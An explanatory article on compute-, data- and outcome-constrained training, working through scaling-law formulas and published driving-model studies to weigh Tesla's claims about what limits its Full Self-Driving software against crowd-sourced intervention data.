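# Outcome-constrained and compute-constrained AI training

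## What it means for training to be limited by compute, data or outcomes

Training a machine learning model means adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit a set of examples. This requires both examples and computation, or compute. Training is compute-constrained when spending more on compute for the existing examples would improve the model more than spending the same amount on new examples. It is data-constrained when the reverse is true. Outcome-constrained training is a form of data-constrained training in which informative events, such as failures, corrections or attempts that somebody has graded, are scarce, even though recordings may be plentiful.

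The distinction matters for forecasting because the remedies differ. A company short of compute can buy chips, but one short of instructive failures has to find or create them. Self-driving cars are a clear example, and Tesla's public statements about its own driving model have made the distinction a matter of dispute.

### One narrow street

A human driver on a narrow street, with parked vehicles on both sides and an oncoming car ahead, pulls into a gap and waits. A recording of those few seconds makes one training example, which consists of the scene and what the driver did next. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), a study from the robotaxi company Waymo, paired five seconds of history with the eleven seconds that followed.

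The model assigns a probability to each movement the driver might make in the scene. The training software compares those probabilities with what the driver did, then adjusts every parameter slightly to make the driver's choice more probable. Repeating this over millions of examples of recorded human behaviour, so that the model learns to copy it, is called imitation learning. In reinforcement learning, the model drives the narrow street itself many times, usually in a simulator, and the software adjusts the parameters according to the score each attempt receives.

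An outcome is what follows from an action. When a car using driver-assistance software meets an oncoming car on a narrow road, for example, the other car may get past, the two cars may end up nose to nose, or the human driver may take control. Taking control is called an intervention, or a disengagement. The Supervised version of Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (FSD), requires a watching driver. The owner's manual page *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations* lists narrow roads with oncoming cars among the places where that driver may have to step in. Miles per intervention is the average distance between interventions, and "critical" interventions are the ones needed for safety. An intervention is usable if it shows a real fault and engineers can turn it into a training example that changes the model. Many are not usable, because the driver was impatient or had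 changed his mind about the route.

### The scaling formula

Researchers measure a model's error as its loss. The loss is the average, across predictions, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to what actually came next. In a language model, what comes next is a token, which is a word or a piece of one. A loss of 1.97 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about one in seven.

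Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls along a smooth power law as model size, data and compute rise together, with diminishing returns if either size or data stays fixed while the other grows. A fitted formula of this kind is a scaling law. The standard one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who fitted it to the final losses of more than 400 language models:

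L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even for an ideal model with unlimited data, because the next word is never wholly predictable. The term A/N^a is the loss added by the model's finite size, and B/D^b is the loss added by training on a finite sample. The constants A, B, a and b come from the fit. Baniodeh and colleagues used the same form for driving, with D counting driving examples instead of tokens. Driving isn't wholly predictable either, since a driver who chose one gap in traffic might equally have chosen the next.

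Training a model takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. As Kaplan and colleagues explain, running the model forward takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out the corrections to the parameters, takes about twice as many, bringing the total to about six. Training the same model on ten times as much data therefore takes about ten times as much compute.

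### A worked case

The original fitting routine stopped too early, and rounding further distorted the published constants. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a published chart and refitted the formula, obtaining E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658.

Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their own result, has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the new constants its size penalty is 0.0815 and its data penalty 0.0752, for a loss of about 1.974. Now hold the data fixed and make the model ten times larger. The size penalty shrinks by a factor of 10^0.3478, or 2.23, to 0.0366, and the loss improves by 0.045. Do the reverse, with the same model and ten times the text, and the data penalty shrinks by a factor of 2.32 to 0.0324, an improvement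 of 0.043. Either run costs ten times the original compute. The two gains are practically equal, which is roughly what compute-optimal means: the split of a compute budget between size and data that gives the lowest loss. (Spending the same tenfold budget on both, with each growing by a factor of 3.16, gives 0.053 and beats either.)

The picture changes if the same 70-billion-parameter model starts with less text, or with more.

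| Starting text | Tokens per parameter | Gain from a 10x larger model | Gain from 10x the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 billion tokens | 2 | 0.045 | 0.099 |
| 1.4 trillion tokens | 20 | 0.045 | 0.043 |
| 14 trillion tokens | 200 | 0.045 | 0.018 |

In the top row, adding text helps over twice as much as enlarging the model, and in the bottom row it helps well under half as much. The ratio changes gradually in between.

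The third column is constant only because the formula adds the two penalties separately. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) measured how size and data interact and found that raising both together helps more than the simple sum implies. The gain from extra size is therefore less than 0.045 when text is scarce and more when it is abundant, so the rows differ more than the table shows. They also found that the additive formula is off by several percent of the loss where size and data are most out of balance. With a loss near 2, that error is as large as the gains in the table, so the outer rows are better evidence of direction than of magnitude.

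Small differences between the gains from size and data deserve even less trust. A twofold difference is worth acting on, but one of a few percent is not. With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues first obtained, the same tenfold steps from Chinchilla give gains of 0.046 for size and 0.068 for data, so changing only the fit makes a balanced model look data-constrained. Even after their correction, Besiroglu and colleagues could narrow the best ratio only to between 4 and 40 tokens per parameter for runs of 10^26 operations or more. The practical rule of about 20 tokens per parameter has held up better than the constants, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms it under a range of perturbations.

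### The equal-cost test

The test, then, is this: which input, if increased at equal cost, improves the model more?

The table counts only the cost of compute, but the cost of getting the examples has to be included too. Suppose that collecting the examples costs as much as training on them. The run with ten times the data then costs twenty times the original compute bill. For the same money, the lab could have trained a model twenty times larger, for a gain of 0.053. In the middle row, that is better than the 0.043 gained from more data, but in the top row more data is still clearly better. Driving examples can be expensive to collect because somebody has to run the cars, sort the recordings and decide what the driver should have done.

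A tie in the table also does not mean that nothing limits training. A lab at the balanced point that has plenty of unused text gains nothing by acquiring more, because it lacks the compute to train on what it already has. If the same lab with the same model had no unused text left, it would be data-constrained.

Published definitions divide a continuum into separate categories. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) considers the extreme case, in which the stock of unique text is fixed and compute is unlimited. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) distinguishes compute-bound, data-bound and model-bound training. In model-bound training, the size of the model determines the lowest achievable loss. For a model of Chinchilla's size, that loss is E + A/N^a, or about 1.90, however much text it is trained on.

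The limits on training also change over time. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites growth of about fourfold a year in the compute used for pre-training, the initial training on bulk text, and 1.03-fold a year in web text. If model size and data grow in equal proportion, fourfold compute requires twice the text each year, so any surplus of text roughly halves annually. A lab with a hundred times more text than it needs would exhaust the surplus in about seven years. Which shortage arrives first also depends on the starting stock. In a forecast that is now some years old, the research institute Epoch AI estimated separate ceilings for power, chips, data and latency through 2030, and found that power would probably be the first limit reached, despite the slow growth of text.

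Whether training is limited by data also depends on the training method. Kim and colleagues fixed their data at 200 million tokens and found that, with standard training, making the model ten times larger improved the loss by less than 0.1, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They then changed only the training method, mainly by using much stronger safeguards against memorising the examples and by averaging several models. These changes improved the loss as much as training on about five times as much data would have.

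### Raw data and informative outcomes

The formula has a single D, which counts every example alike. On a road this hides a great deal.

On an empty motorway, the driver stays in lane, and a competent model had already assigned that choice a probability of 99 percent, so the loss is 0.01. In this kind of training, the push on the model's output is proportional to the probability it did not assign to the right answer, here 1 percent. On the narrow street, the model assigned only 5 percent to pulling into the gap, so the loss is 3.0 and the push is 95 times stronger. A billion miles of the motorway would raise D enormously but barely change the model. This is consistent with the fitted curve, which describes the effect of adding more data of the same mix, not of adding only the dull part.

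Developers of driverless cars try to train on the most useful data. For the Waymo study, Baniodeh and colleagues started with nearly six million drives by safety drivers, then filtered them and removed duplicates to get a "valid, interesting and diverse" set of 5.6 million miles, or 447,000 hours. Motional has built a data-mining tool to find the most valuable recordings faster, though the benefits it reports are the company's own claims. GM's engineers simulate hazardous scenarios because nobody could safely encounter them on real roads, as they explain in *Training driving AI at 50,000× real time*. Data quality also affects how much text a language model needs, and Besiroglu and colleagues cite work on the DeepSeek model in which better data lowered the optimal number of tokens per parameter.

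Uneventful miles are useful because they teach ordinary driving, and a fleet has to cover them to encounter rare events. But an intervention provides evidence of what this particular model does wrong, which a recording of good human driving does not. For example, a careful human never leaves the car stranded halfway past a parked van, so no recording of careful humans shows how to get out of that position.

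"Outcome-constrained" is a descriptive label for a shortage of such events and does not appear to be an established technical term. *Outcome-Constrained Large Language Models for Countering Hate Speech* (Hong and Blanco, 2024) uses the phrase in an unrelated sense, for text generation that aims at a desired result in a conversation, such as less incivility in the replies.

### Four limits that look alike

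A self-driving car programme can stall because it lacks training compute, usable examples, validation or computing capacity on the car's own chip. These shortages look much the same from outside, because in each case the improved car isn't released.

When training compute is the limit, the company has good examples of the narrow street in storage but too few chips to train on them properly, so a larger cluster helps immediately. If the company instead lacks usable examples, it has already trained on the known cases, and further passes over them bring little improvement. It then needs new faults, which can come from the fleet, test drivers or a world model (a learned simulator that generates what would happen after an action).

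Validation tests whether a trained model is good enough, or better than the one before it. An open-loop test compares the model's plan for the narrow street with a recorded drive. A closed-loop test lets the model drive and includes the consequences of its actions, such as blocking the road after stopping late. Fleet statistics are closer to real use but can be biased. In *Article 39*, a page of evidence on FSD (Supervised), Tesla acknowledges that drivers choose where and when to switch the system on, which can bias a comparison with manual driving, and that its fixed-route tests in six European cities only partly address this. A company short of validation may already have the better model but be unable to show it, and more training compute or training examples would not speed up the release.

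The car's chip also limits the number of parameters, N. The model has to respond to an oncoming car in time, on hardware that also handles other work. *AV Compute*, an engineering account from Cruise, General Motors' now-closed robotaxi business, describes several AI models sharing the work from perception to control. With N capped, extra training compute can go only into more examples or more passes over the old ones, and the loss stays above E + A/N^a. Many language-model developers choose a similar limit. They train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter because small models are cheap to run, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. How tight the cap is for driving is still an empirical question, and Baniodeh and colleagues found that compute-optimal driving models were relatively small. A carmaker that says it needs more compute could mean in the data centre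 or in the car, and new chips in one don't relieve a shortage in the other.

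## What Tesla and its critics say limits its driving model

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, initially said that training compute limited FSD. He made the claim in a post in August 2023, and on the third-quarter earnings call of 18 October 2023 he called training "the fundamental limiting factor on progress with full self-driving", according to CapEdge's transcript. Tesla had just finished a cluster of 10,000 H100s, then Nvidia's leading chip for training AI, and Musk said the company had rushed it into service because training compute was short.

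Five months later, on 22 March 2024, he wrote in a post that improvement would "accelerate dramatically now that we are no longer AI training compute constrained". Teslarati, a news site that follows the company closely, quoted the post in *Tesla no longer AI training compute constrained* (2024).

On 7 May 2024, Musk replied to a half-hour investor discussion of FSD, writing, "Only about 1/10,000 of distance driven is useful for training." He said compute had been the limiting factor, "but now it is validation, as the interventions are so rare". Visconti (2024) reproduced the reply in full, and most of the disagreement over what limits Tesla is about how to interpret it.

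### What the May 2024 post does and doesn't claim

Musk named validation in his post, not training examples. Visconti took the post to mean that Tesla had run short of useful data and should collect as many training miles as possible. The claim that driving progress is data-limited is an interpretation that goes a step beyond what Musk wrote.

The fraction of one in ten thousand doesn't supply that step, because it doesn't show whether the useful miles are enough. FSD customers had driven about 1.3 billion miles by then, so about 130,000 would be useful, far fewer than the 5.6 million miles Waymo kept for its scaling study. But Musk may have meant all miles driven in Teslas, with FSD on or off. Tesla describes its network as learning to imitate safe, high-quality human driving, and a human who handles a strange junction well produces a useful example without any intervention. If manual driving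 counts, there could be many times more than 130,000 useful miles.

The rarity of interventions bears on both interpretations. To compare two builds of the software on the road, engineers need enough interventions from each to tell them apart, so rarer interventions mean more miles of testing. Rarer interventions also mean fewer corrections to train on. Musk drew only the conclusion about testing, though he may have been using "validation" loosely. The possible limits lead to different predictions:

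| If the limit is | What would speed FSD up | What outsiders should see |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | More test drivers, better simulators, quicker ways to compare builds | Finished builds waiting for release; faults that surface only after a wide release |
| Usable failures to train on | Harder roads, better searches of fleet recordings, simulated faults | Quick fixes wherever examples are plentiful; slower gains as interventions grow rarer |
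| Training compute | A larger cluster | Better driving soon after new chips start work, even with the same data |

Tesla may already have a better model than the one in customers' cars if validation is the limit, but that model doesn't yet exist if the limit is a shortage of usable failures. A forecaster who confuses the two will misjudge how a larger fleet affects Tesla, because more cars bring in more failures but don't necessarily shorten pre-release testing.

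### The claim on later earnings calls

Musk's remarks about chips on the call of 22 October 2025 suggest that compute still mattered. According to Teslarati's live blog, he wanted an oversupply of AI5, Tesla's next chip for its cars, and said that any surplus could be used for training in the data centre. He also promised to be very cautious about removing the safety drivers from Tesla's robotaxis in Austin. That caution is about proving that the software is safe, which is closer to the validation problem than to a shortage of training data.

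On Tesla's fourth-quarter earnings call in January 2026, Musk warned that the supply of chips from outside manufacturers would reach a ceiling within three to four years. Teslarati recounted the warning when he launched Terafab, a chip factory that Tesla is planning with his other companies. Also in January, Musk said safe unsupervised driving would require roughly 10 billion miles of driving data. Electrek, a news site for electric vehicles, called that figure a moved goalpost.

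By the call of 22 July 2026, Tesla's robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles without a human supervisor and with "zero notable incidents", according to the company's AI chief (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). The word "notable" leaves room for other incidents. The distance is also too short to be strong evidence of safety, because an average American driver would more likely than not cover 380,000 miles without a crash.

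On the latest call, on 21 October 2026, Ashok Elluswamy, who runs Tesla's self-driving work, said that the main barriers to expanding the robotaxi service were still technological and might become mainly regulatory in the first or second quarter of 2027, according to ABC Color's *Tesla prevé ampliar su flota de robotaxis a millones de vehículos* (2026). "Technological" could cover training compute, training examples, validation or the chip in the car. For the rest of 2026, Tesla still planned to extend the service to all hours, faster roads and a wider range of weather. In early September the paid service still stopped at 10 p.m., and Elluswamy linked night-time operation to technology due in version 15 of FSD, as Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026) reported. This suggests that the system lacked a capability, which slow testing alone wouldn't explain.

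Some delays come from outside the driving model. Elluswamy expected the first customer-owned cars to join the robotaxi fleet around the second quarter of 2027, after Tesla had connected them to its systems for managing the fleet and restricting where it operates. *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”* (苏, 2026) includes the exchange in an abridged Chinese record of the call.

Musk was more specific about Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot. Asked whether crowd-sourced training data was its main bottleneck, he said no and named unsolved problems in the design of the AI. He added that Optimus, unlike the car, has no large fleet already in use to supply data, so Tesla must build the robots first and let them learn by practice. Musk was treating the car's data as an advantage, which makes it harder to argue that Tesla now lacks driving data in general. It may still have too few examples of particular failures.

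### Does the spending on compute contradict the claim?

Tesla plans to have 400 megawatts of training capacity by the end of 2026. 苏 gives more than 105 megawatts for Cortex 1, the first of its Texas clusters, and more than 120 for Cortex 2, so the plan implies adding up to 175 megawatts in a single quarter. The cluster that Musk announced in October 2023 would have drawn about 14 megawatts, assuming roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip including servers and cooling. Tesla's planned capacity is nearly thirty times that, and its chips will do more work per watt. This expansion suggests that Tesla still needs more training compute.

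There are several innocent explanations. The capacity serves Optimus as well as the cars, and Tesla doesn't publish the split. Compute can also support validation, since a simulator can test a new build on thousands of virtual streets before a test driver takes it out. The model is also growing, and Tesla has described version 15 as having roughly ten times more parameters than earlier builds. By the 6ND rule, training a model ten times larger takes ten times the compute on the same examples, or a hundred times if the number of examples also grows tenfold. A cluster that was ample for the March 2024 model could easily be too small for version 15.

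Terafab is weaker evidence that Tesla lacks computing power for training than its price of $20 billion to $25 billion suggests. Musk intends most of its output for satellites, and the AI5 chips planned for the rest are primarily for running models in cars and robots rather than training them.

So the spending doesn't contradict the May 2024 post, which described one model at one time. It does count against the stronger claim that more compute can no longer help Tesla's driving software. The limit has probably moved at least twice, away from compute in early 2024 and then partly back towards it as the model grew. Tesla has published nothing that would let outsiders apply the equal-cost test, such as the gain from a larger training run compared with the gain from an equally expensive batch of new examples.

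### What the critics count

Tesla's critics mostly point out that the cars still make dangerous mistakes. Their main evidence is the FSD Community Tracker, a crowd-sourced record hosted by Elias Martinez, one of the first FSD testers. Drivers use the car's screen to log problems as they happen. The tracker classes a disengagement as critical when safety is at stake, for example when the driver has to avoid an accident, stop the car from running a red light or get it off the wrong side of the road. Disengaging because the car is in the wrong lane, or as a courtesy to another driver, counts as non-critical.

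In February 2025 the tracker showed 489 miles per critical intervention for version 13, against an average of 183 for the version 12.5 builds. Electrek pointed out that this was a 2.7-fold improvement, while Tesla had promised five- to sixfold. By July 2025 the figure for the latest build had dropped to about 340. In *‘Elon is gambling’* (Hetzner, 2025), Martinez called Musk's claim that Tesla was having a hard time finding disengagements "such BS". He said Tesla's software had improved a lot in four years but was still running red lights and driving on the wrong side of the road.

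The most recent figure is much better. Roth's *The Tracker Shows a Collapse*, a statistical analysis on a personal blog, put version 14 at about 1,950 miles in June 2026.

Critics compare these numbers with 700,000 miles, roughly the average distance between crashes for American drivers. Electrek noted that Elluswamy made the comparison himself when he said that critical interventions would have to be as rare as crashes are for human drivers before the system could drive unsupervised.

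| Date | FSD version | Miles per critical intervention | Improvement needed to reach 700,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 13 | 489 | about 1,430-fold |
| July 2025 | 13.2.9 | about 340 | about 2,060-fold |
| June 2026 | 14 | about 1,950 | about 360-fold |

Martinez was right that Tesla could find disengagements. Amar Ujala's *टेस्ला एफएसडी की बड़ी छलांग* reports that the company's public counter passed 18 billion FSD miles on 24 November 2026, a little over three weeks after passing 17 billion. At one critical intervention per 1,950 miles, that last billion would include about half a million interventions. Many will repeat faults that Tesla already knows about, and others won't be usable for training, but at that rate Tesla has no simple shortage of failures.

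Only a small group of drivers tests a new build before release. At the June 2026 rate, a test driver who covers 200 miles a day would wait about ten days for one critical intervention. Interventions can therefore be plentiful across the fleet but too rare for validation, which is a reason to take Musk's word "validation" literally. The argument was much weaker in 2024, when version 12.5 averaged 183 miles between critical interventions. The same driver would have had about one a day, and a hundred such drivers would have given Tesla plenty of evidence within a week or two. Musk's claim looks premature when he made it but more plausible now.

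The tracker also provides a rough check on his March 2024 prediction that progress would "accelerate dramatically" once compute was no longer short. Version 12.5, released that summer, did no better than the 208 miles that Roth gives for a well-sampled build of version 11. Clear improvement came with version 13, around the end of the year. Better training compute may have contributed after a delay, but Tesla was also changing the software's design, and the tracker can't separate the two effects.

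### How far to trust the tracker

The February 2025 figure is based on about 31 critical interventions in roughly 15,000 miles of driving. With so few interventions, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 340 to 710 miles between them. The evidence for a decline during 2025 is somewhat stronger. Electrek's *Tesla self-driving videos don’t do anything, give us the data* reported 342 miles between critical interventions on the latest build, based on 40,000 miles of driving, compared with an average above 500 on earlier builds, based on more than 50,000 miles. A change in who was driving, or where, could still explain the decline.

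Small samples can also make Tesla's software look better than it is. Version 14.1 peaked at 9,300 city miles per critical intervention among early-access drivers, mostly because there was so little data. When the figure plunged after the wider release of 14.2, Roth tested whether the software had become much worse. Inexperienced newcomers didn't explain the drop, since excluding testers with under 50 miles changed the share of drives without a disengagement by no more than half a percentage point. Among the 17 testers with usable records for both versions 13 and 14, the share of drives free of critical disengagements had risen by an average of 1.6 points.

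Roth did find one real step backwards. Build 14.3.2 brought back phantom braking (braking for no visible reason) and navigation failures, and performance began to recover in 14.3.3. A validation shortage would let faults like these reach customers, but so would an ordinary rushed release, so one bad build is weak evidence of a shortage.

Roth is less convincing in treating it as a sign of reliable software that 76 percent of tester records for version 14 contain no critical disengagement, because that figure depends heavily on how far the testers drove. At a true rate of one critical disengagement per 1,950 miles, about 76 percent of testers would have a clean record after only 535 miles each. The finding is still evidence that critical disengagements have become hard to measure with a few hundred volunteers, and Tesla's engineers face the same difficulty on a larger scale.

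The mix of roads can also mislead. Part of the jump in the tracker's highway figure to 723 miles was a one-off, because Tesla had only recently moved highway driving onto the neural network that already handled city streets. Musk cited that figure in January 2025 as proof of exponential improvement. The city-only figure was 40 miles, up from 21, Fortune (2025) reported. The highway figure slipped to 624 once the tracker had almost twice as much data.

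Tesla's cars also give drivers a reason not to intervene, because they display a streak of miles without a manual takeover. One owner has publicly passed 25,000 miles. InsideEVs' *Critics Slam Tesla's Gamification Of FSD As Driver Hits 25,000-Mile Streak* describes a video in which his car drives past a do-not-enter sign, and reports that other drivers press the Park button to stop the car without ending their streaks. These are anecdotes, and nobody has published an estimate of how common the behaviour is. When a driver lets a fault pass, Tesla's logs contain no intervention, and the company loses a correction it could have trained on.

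The 700,000-mile benchmark has a more basic flaw: it compares interventions with crashes. A driver who grabs the wheel as the car drifts towards a kerb has made a critical intervention, but the car might have corrected itself. If FSD drove 700,000 miles between critical interventions, it would therefore be safer than the average driver, possibly by a wide margin. Roth estimates that Waymo removed its safety drivers when its cars were driving about 30,000 city miles between disengagements, and Tesla already carries passengers without an onboard monitor in several cities. A fair comparison depends on the share of critical interventions that would otherwise have ended in a collision, which no public dataset contains. Roth's figure of 2,700 critical disengagements for every major crash doesn't provide that share, because those crashes happened with a human ready to take over.

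Crashes in the robotaxi service are a more direct measure. Fortune (2026) reported 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles. This rate still can't be compared directly with the 700,000 figure, because the two counts may include collisions of different severity.

### What Tesla doesn't publish

Tesla could settle much of this by releasing its miles per intervention for each build, separated by road type. It appears to track a similar figure, since its September 2024 roadmap claimed roughly three times more miles between necessary interventions for version 12.5.2. Electrek complained that the roadmap gave no baseline. The tracker then showed 35 miles for that build, based on only 2,500 miles of data, compared with 174 for its predecessors. According to Electrek, Musk's estimates that year were a five- to tenfold gain for version 12.4 and a doubling for version 12.5. Tesla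 stopped its monthly roadmap updates after two months.

Tesla reports 40 to 69 percent fewer major collisions with FSD (Supervised) than in its manually driven cars with active safety features, depending on the type of road. These comparisons are biased because drivers choose when to switch the system on. They also measure the software and the supervising driver together, so a collision rate can fall because the model has improved or because drivers catch its mistakes. Intervention data would be needed to tell which.

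In April 2026, Musk claimed that FSD could make driving ten times safer. Electrek's *Musk falsely claims Tesla FSD is 10X safer than humans* (2026) objected that Tesla had never released data to support anything close to that. Hetzner reported that Tesla has also pressed federal regulators to keep its robotaxi safety record confidential for business reasons. The secrecy may make commercial sense, but it means that no public evidence supports Musk's statement about validation.

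### Other developers

Other companies also discard most of their recorded driving. The practices already described at Waymo, Motional and GM are consistent with a shift from collecting volume to looking for rare cases, but they don't establish one. A company with more data than it could ever use would also select what to train on, because an uneventful mile takes as much compute to train on as an instructive one. Tesla's account includes no evidence like Waymo's scaling study.

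## Checking the claim against scaling curves for driving models

Tesla hasn't published a scaling curve for its driving model, but other developers have published theirs. Checking the claim against them requires two plots, one of error against the amount of driving data for a model of fixed size, and one of error against model size for a fixed set of data. If error is still falling with data but has levelled off with size, the model is short of examples. If the reverse is true, a larger model would help more, along with the compute to train it. If both curves are falling, deciding between the two explanations requires the equal-cost test. If both are flat, the problem may be the labels, the sensors or the measure of error.

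Training time can distort the comparison. If researchers train longer on larger datasets, compute rises along with data, so part of the gain on the data curve comes from compute. If they instead fix the number of training steps, the model sees each example fewer times as the dataset grows, which can make extra data look less useful than it is.

Most of the studies measure error as the distance in metres between the path the model plans and the path the human driver took. Average displacement error covers the whole path, and final displacement error covers only its end point. Both are measured in open-loop tests.

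### What Waymo found when size and data grew together

Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 models, with 0.9 million to 118 million parameters, at seven levels of training compute spanning a more than hundredfold range. At each level they looked for the split between model size and data that gave the lowest loss. The best model size grew in proportion to C^0.63, where C is training compute, and the best number of examples in proportion to C^0.44. With ten times the compute, the model should be about 4.3 times as large and the dataset about 2.8 times as large. When they say that model size should grow 1.5 times as fast as data, they mean the ratio of the two exponents. The exponents' margins of error are 0.08 and 0.06, so the true ratio could be close to one.

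Driving models need many examples, although that ratio, taken alone, suggests that they need parameters more. At the same level of compute, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model, which means that far more of the compute went into examples. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that driving models need so many examples because most recordings show dull driving, such as going straight. A developer in Waymo's position would need a great deal of data to begin with, and would then add parameters somewhat faster than data as its cluster grew.

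The loss also began to level off at the highest budgets. Some of the remaining loss must be E, the irreducible part of the scaling formula, but Baniodeh and colleagues put more weight on the limited size of the dataset, the heavy overlap between examples (they cut a new one from the recordings every 1.5 seconds) and the simplified scene descriptions that the models received instead of camera images. If they are right, better data would lower the level at which the loss flattens, though the curve can't show by how much.

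Ordinary driving data may be less scarce than it appears from mileage alone, because every recording also shows other road users. When the Waymo team trained models only on other road users' movements, ten observed miles were as useful as two to three miles driven by a safety driver. All the observations came from Waymo's own cars, so footage from elsewhere could be less useful per mile.

### The price of a 10 percent gain

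Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, used up to 4 million demonstrations, or about 30,000 hours of driving, in work with the Chinese carmaker Li Auto. Their network takes in camera images and laser scans and puts out a planned path. They fitted five models with a simple power law:

Y = 0.6833 × X^−0.188

Y is the average displacement error on a normalised scale, and X is the amount of training data. To cut the error by 10 percent, the data has to grow by a factor k, where k^−0.188 = 0.9, so k is about 1.75. A developer with 4 million demonstrations would need 3 million more, or about 22,500 hours of driving. The next 10 percent would again take 75 percent more data, and halving the original error would take about 40 times the original data.

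Zheng and colleagues trained each model until it stopped improving, which took 600,000 steps on the smallest dataset and 31 million on the largest, where they also used eight times as many chips. Their curve therefore shows the combined effect of more driving data and more compute.

The same question gets a very different answer from Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. At the chipmaker Nvidia, they trained a simple camera-based network on datasets that doubled in size from 16 hours to 8,192 hours, and measured the final displacement error three seconds ahead. Their best-fitting formula has a floor:

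y = 0.543 + 1.358 × x^−0.396

Here x is the number of hours of data, and y is the error relative to the model trained on 16 hours. At 8,192 hours the formula gives 0.581. A 10 percent improvement would bring that to 0.523, which is below the floor of 0.543, so no amount of similar driving data would achieve it with this network. Naumann and colleagues extrapolate that a 1 percent gain would take about 4,000 more hours, a 3 percent gain 29,000 and a 5 percent gain 273,000. Increasing the data by 75 percent yields a 10 percent improvement on the Li Auto curve and 1.3 percent on this one.

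Even these estimates are probably optimistic. When Naumann and colleagues fitted the formula to datasets of up to 2,048 hours, it predicted that 4,793 hours would be enough to reach an error that actually took 8,192 hours. The Li Auto formula is worse for long extrapolations because it implies that enough data would remove the error entirely. It is safer to use for a 75 percent increase in data than for a fortyfold increase.

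The floor at 0.543 is specific to a network with 18.4 million parameters. Naumann and colleagues also trained a version with 31.5 million parameters, which matched the smaller network's best result with only about 3,000 hours of data, 63 percent less. The smaller network's limited capacity largely explains why more data seemed to stop helping. The reduction was more in driving hours than in compute, because the researchers made more passes over the smaller datasets.

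### Larger models on the same data

Two later studies also varied both data and model size, and their largest models had billions of parameters. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), also from Nvidia, tests a 0.5-billion-parameter model trained on 100,000 to 2 million video clips with a fixed number of training steps, and compares it with models of 3 billion and 7 billion parameters trained on identical data. *DriveVLA-W0* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2025) uses a private dataset of up to 70 million frames and compares several architectures, including two versions of a driving network called TransFuser with 50 million and 7 billion parameters.

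| Study | More data, same model | Larger model, same data |
|---|---|---|
| Naumann and colleagues | 2x the hours (4,096 to 8,192): error 2.6% lower | 1.7x the parameters: same error with 63% less data |
| *Alpamayo-R1* | 4x the clips (500,000 to 2 million): error 0.7% lower | 14x the parameters: error 11% lower |
| Li and colleagues, TransFuser | 100x the frames (700,000 to 70 million): error 28% lower for the small model, 43% for the large one | 140x the parameters: error 22% higher on 700,000 frames, 3% lower on 70 million |

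Nvidia's results favour larger models and Li and colleagues' results favour more data, but neither comparison holds cost equal. A model with 14 times the parameters needs roughly 14 times the compute for each example. The smallest Alpamayo model also used a different image encoder from the larger two. Alpamayo-R1's data curve is nearly flat, perhaps partly because the number of training steps was fixed, which left the model too little training time to benefit from 2 million clips.

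The scaling formula also predicts this disagreement between developers who start with different amounts of data. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 700,000 frames has far too few examples and does worse than a small one. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) applied language-model methods to predicting traffic. Doubling an already large model improved accuracy by only 2 percent and brought signs of overfitting, because the researchers had run out of data. Developers with more data can still gain from larger models. In *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026), larger models for generating driving video kept reaching lower losses on a fixed collection of recordings. The paper predicted the loss of a 9-billion-parameter model to within 3.6 percent before the model was trained.

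The training task affects how much a model learns from each recording. A standard driving model learns from the path the driver took, which is only a few numbers per scene. Li and colleagues added a second task, predicting future camera images, which gives the model much more to learn from the same frames. For one architecture, a hundredfold increase in data lowered the error by 4 percent when the model trained on the path alone, and by 34 percent when it also predicted images. They conclude that models trained only on the driver's actions quickly saturate. However, their other architecture improved by 22 percent without the image task, and their test set has only 100 scenarios, so the saturation may be specific to one design.

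Extra driving data may also fail to help because it is repetitive or poorly labeled. *STELLAR* (2026), which covers models that detect objects around the car, didn't find the strong, regular gains familiar from language models. It attributes this to the quality of automatic labels and the redundancy of driving recordings, but tests neither explanation.

None of these curves shows a general point at which compute stops helping, but they suggest that a company with as much ordinary driving data as Tesla would run short of something else first. Tesla's customers have driven more than 3,000 times as many miles with FSD as Waymo used for its study. Even if Tesla keeps data from only a thousandth of those miles, it probably doesn't need more ordinary miles to lower its average error.

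### Ordinary driving dominates the average

These curves are hard to apply to Tesla because average error is a poor measure of the events that lead to a critical intervention. In Naumann and colleagues' data, 91.8 percent of the driving was lane keeping, 5.2 percent was turns and 3 percent was lane changes. With the full dataset, the final error in turns was 1.73 metres, about twice the 0.88 metres for lane keeping, but turns are too rare to move the average much.

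Faults that matter for safety are far rarer than turns. Suppose a model plans a path that is 50 metres wrong in one scene out of a million. That fault adds 0.00005 metres to an average error of about 0.9 metres, so the scaling curve would look the same if engineers fixed it completely. The curve could also keep falling while the fault remained, because the model was getting slightly better at staying in lane.

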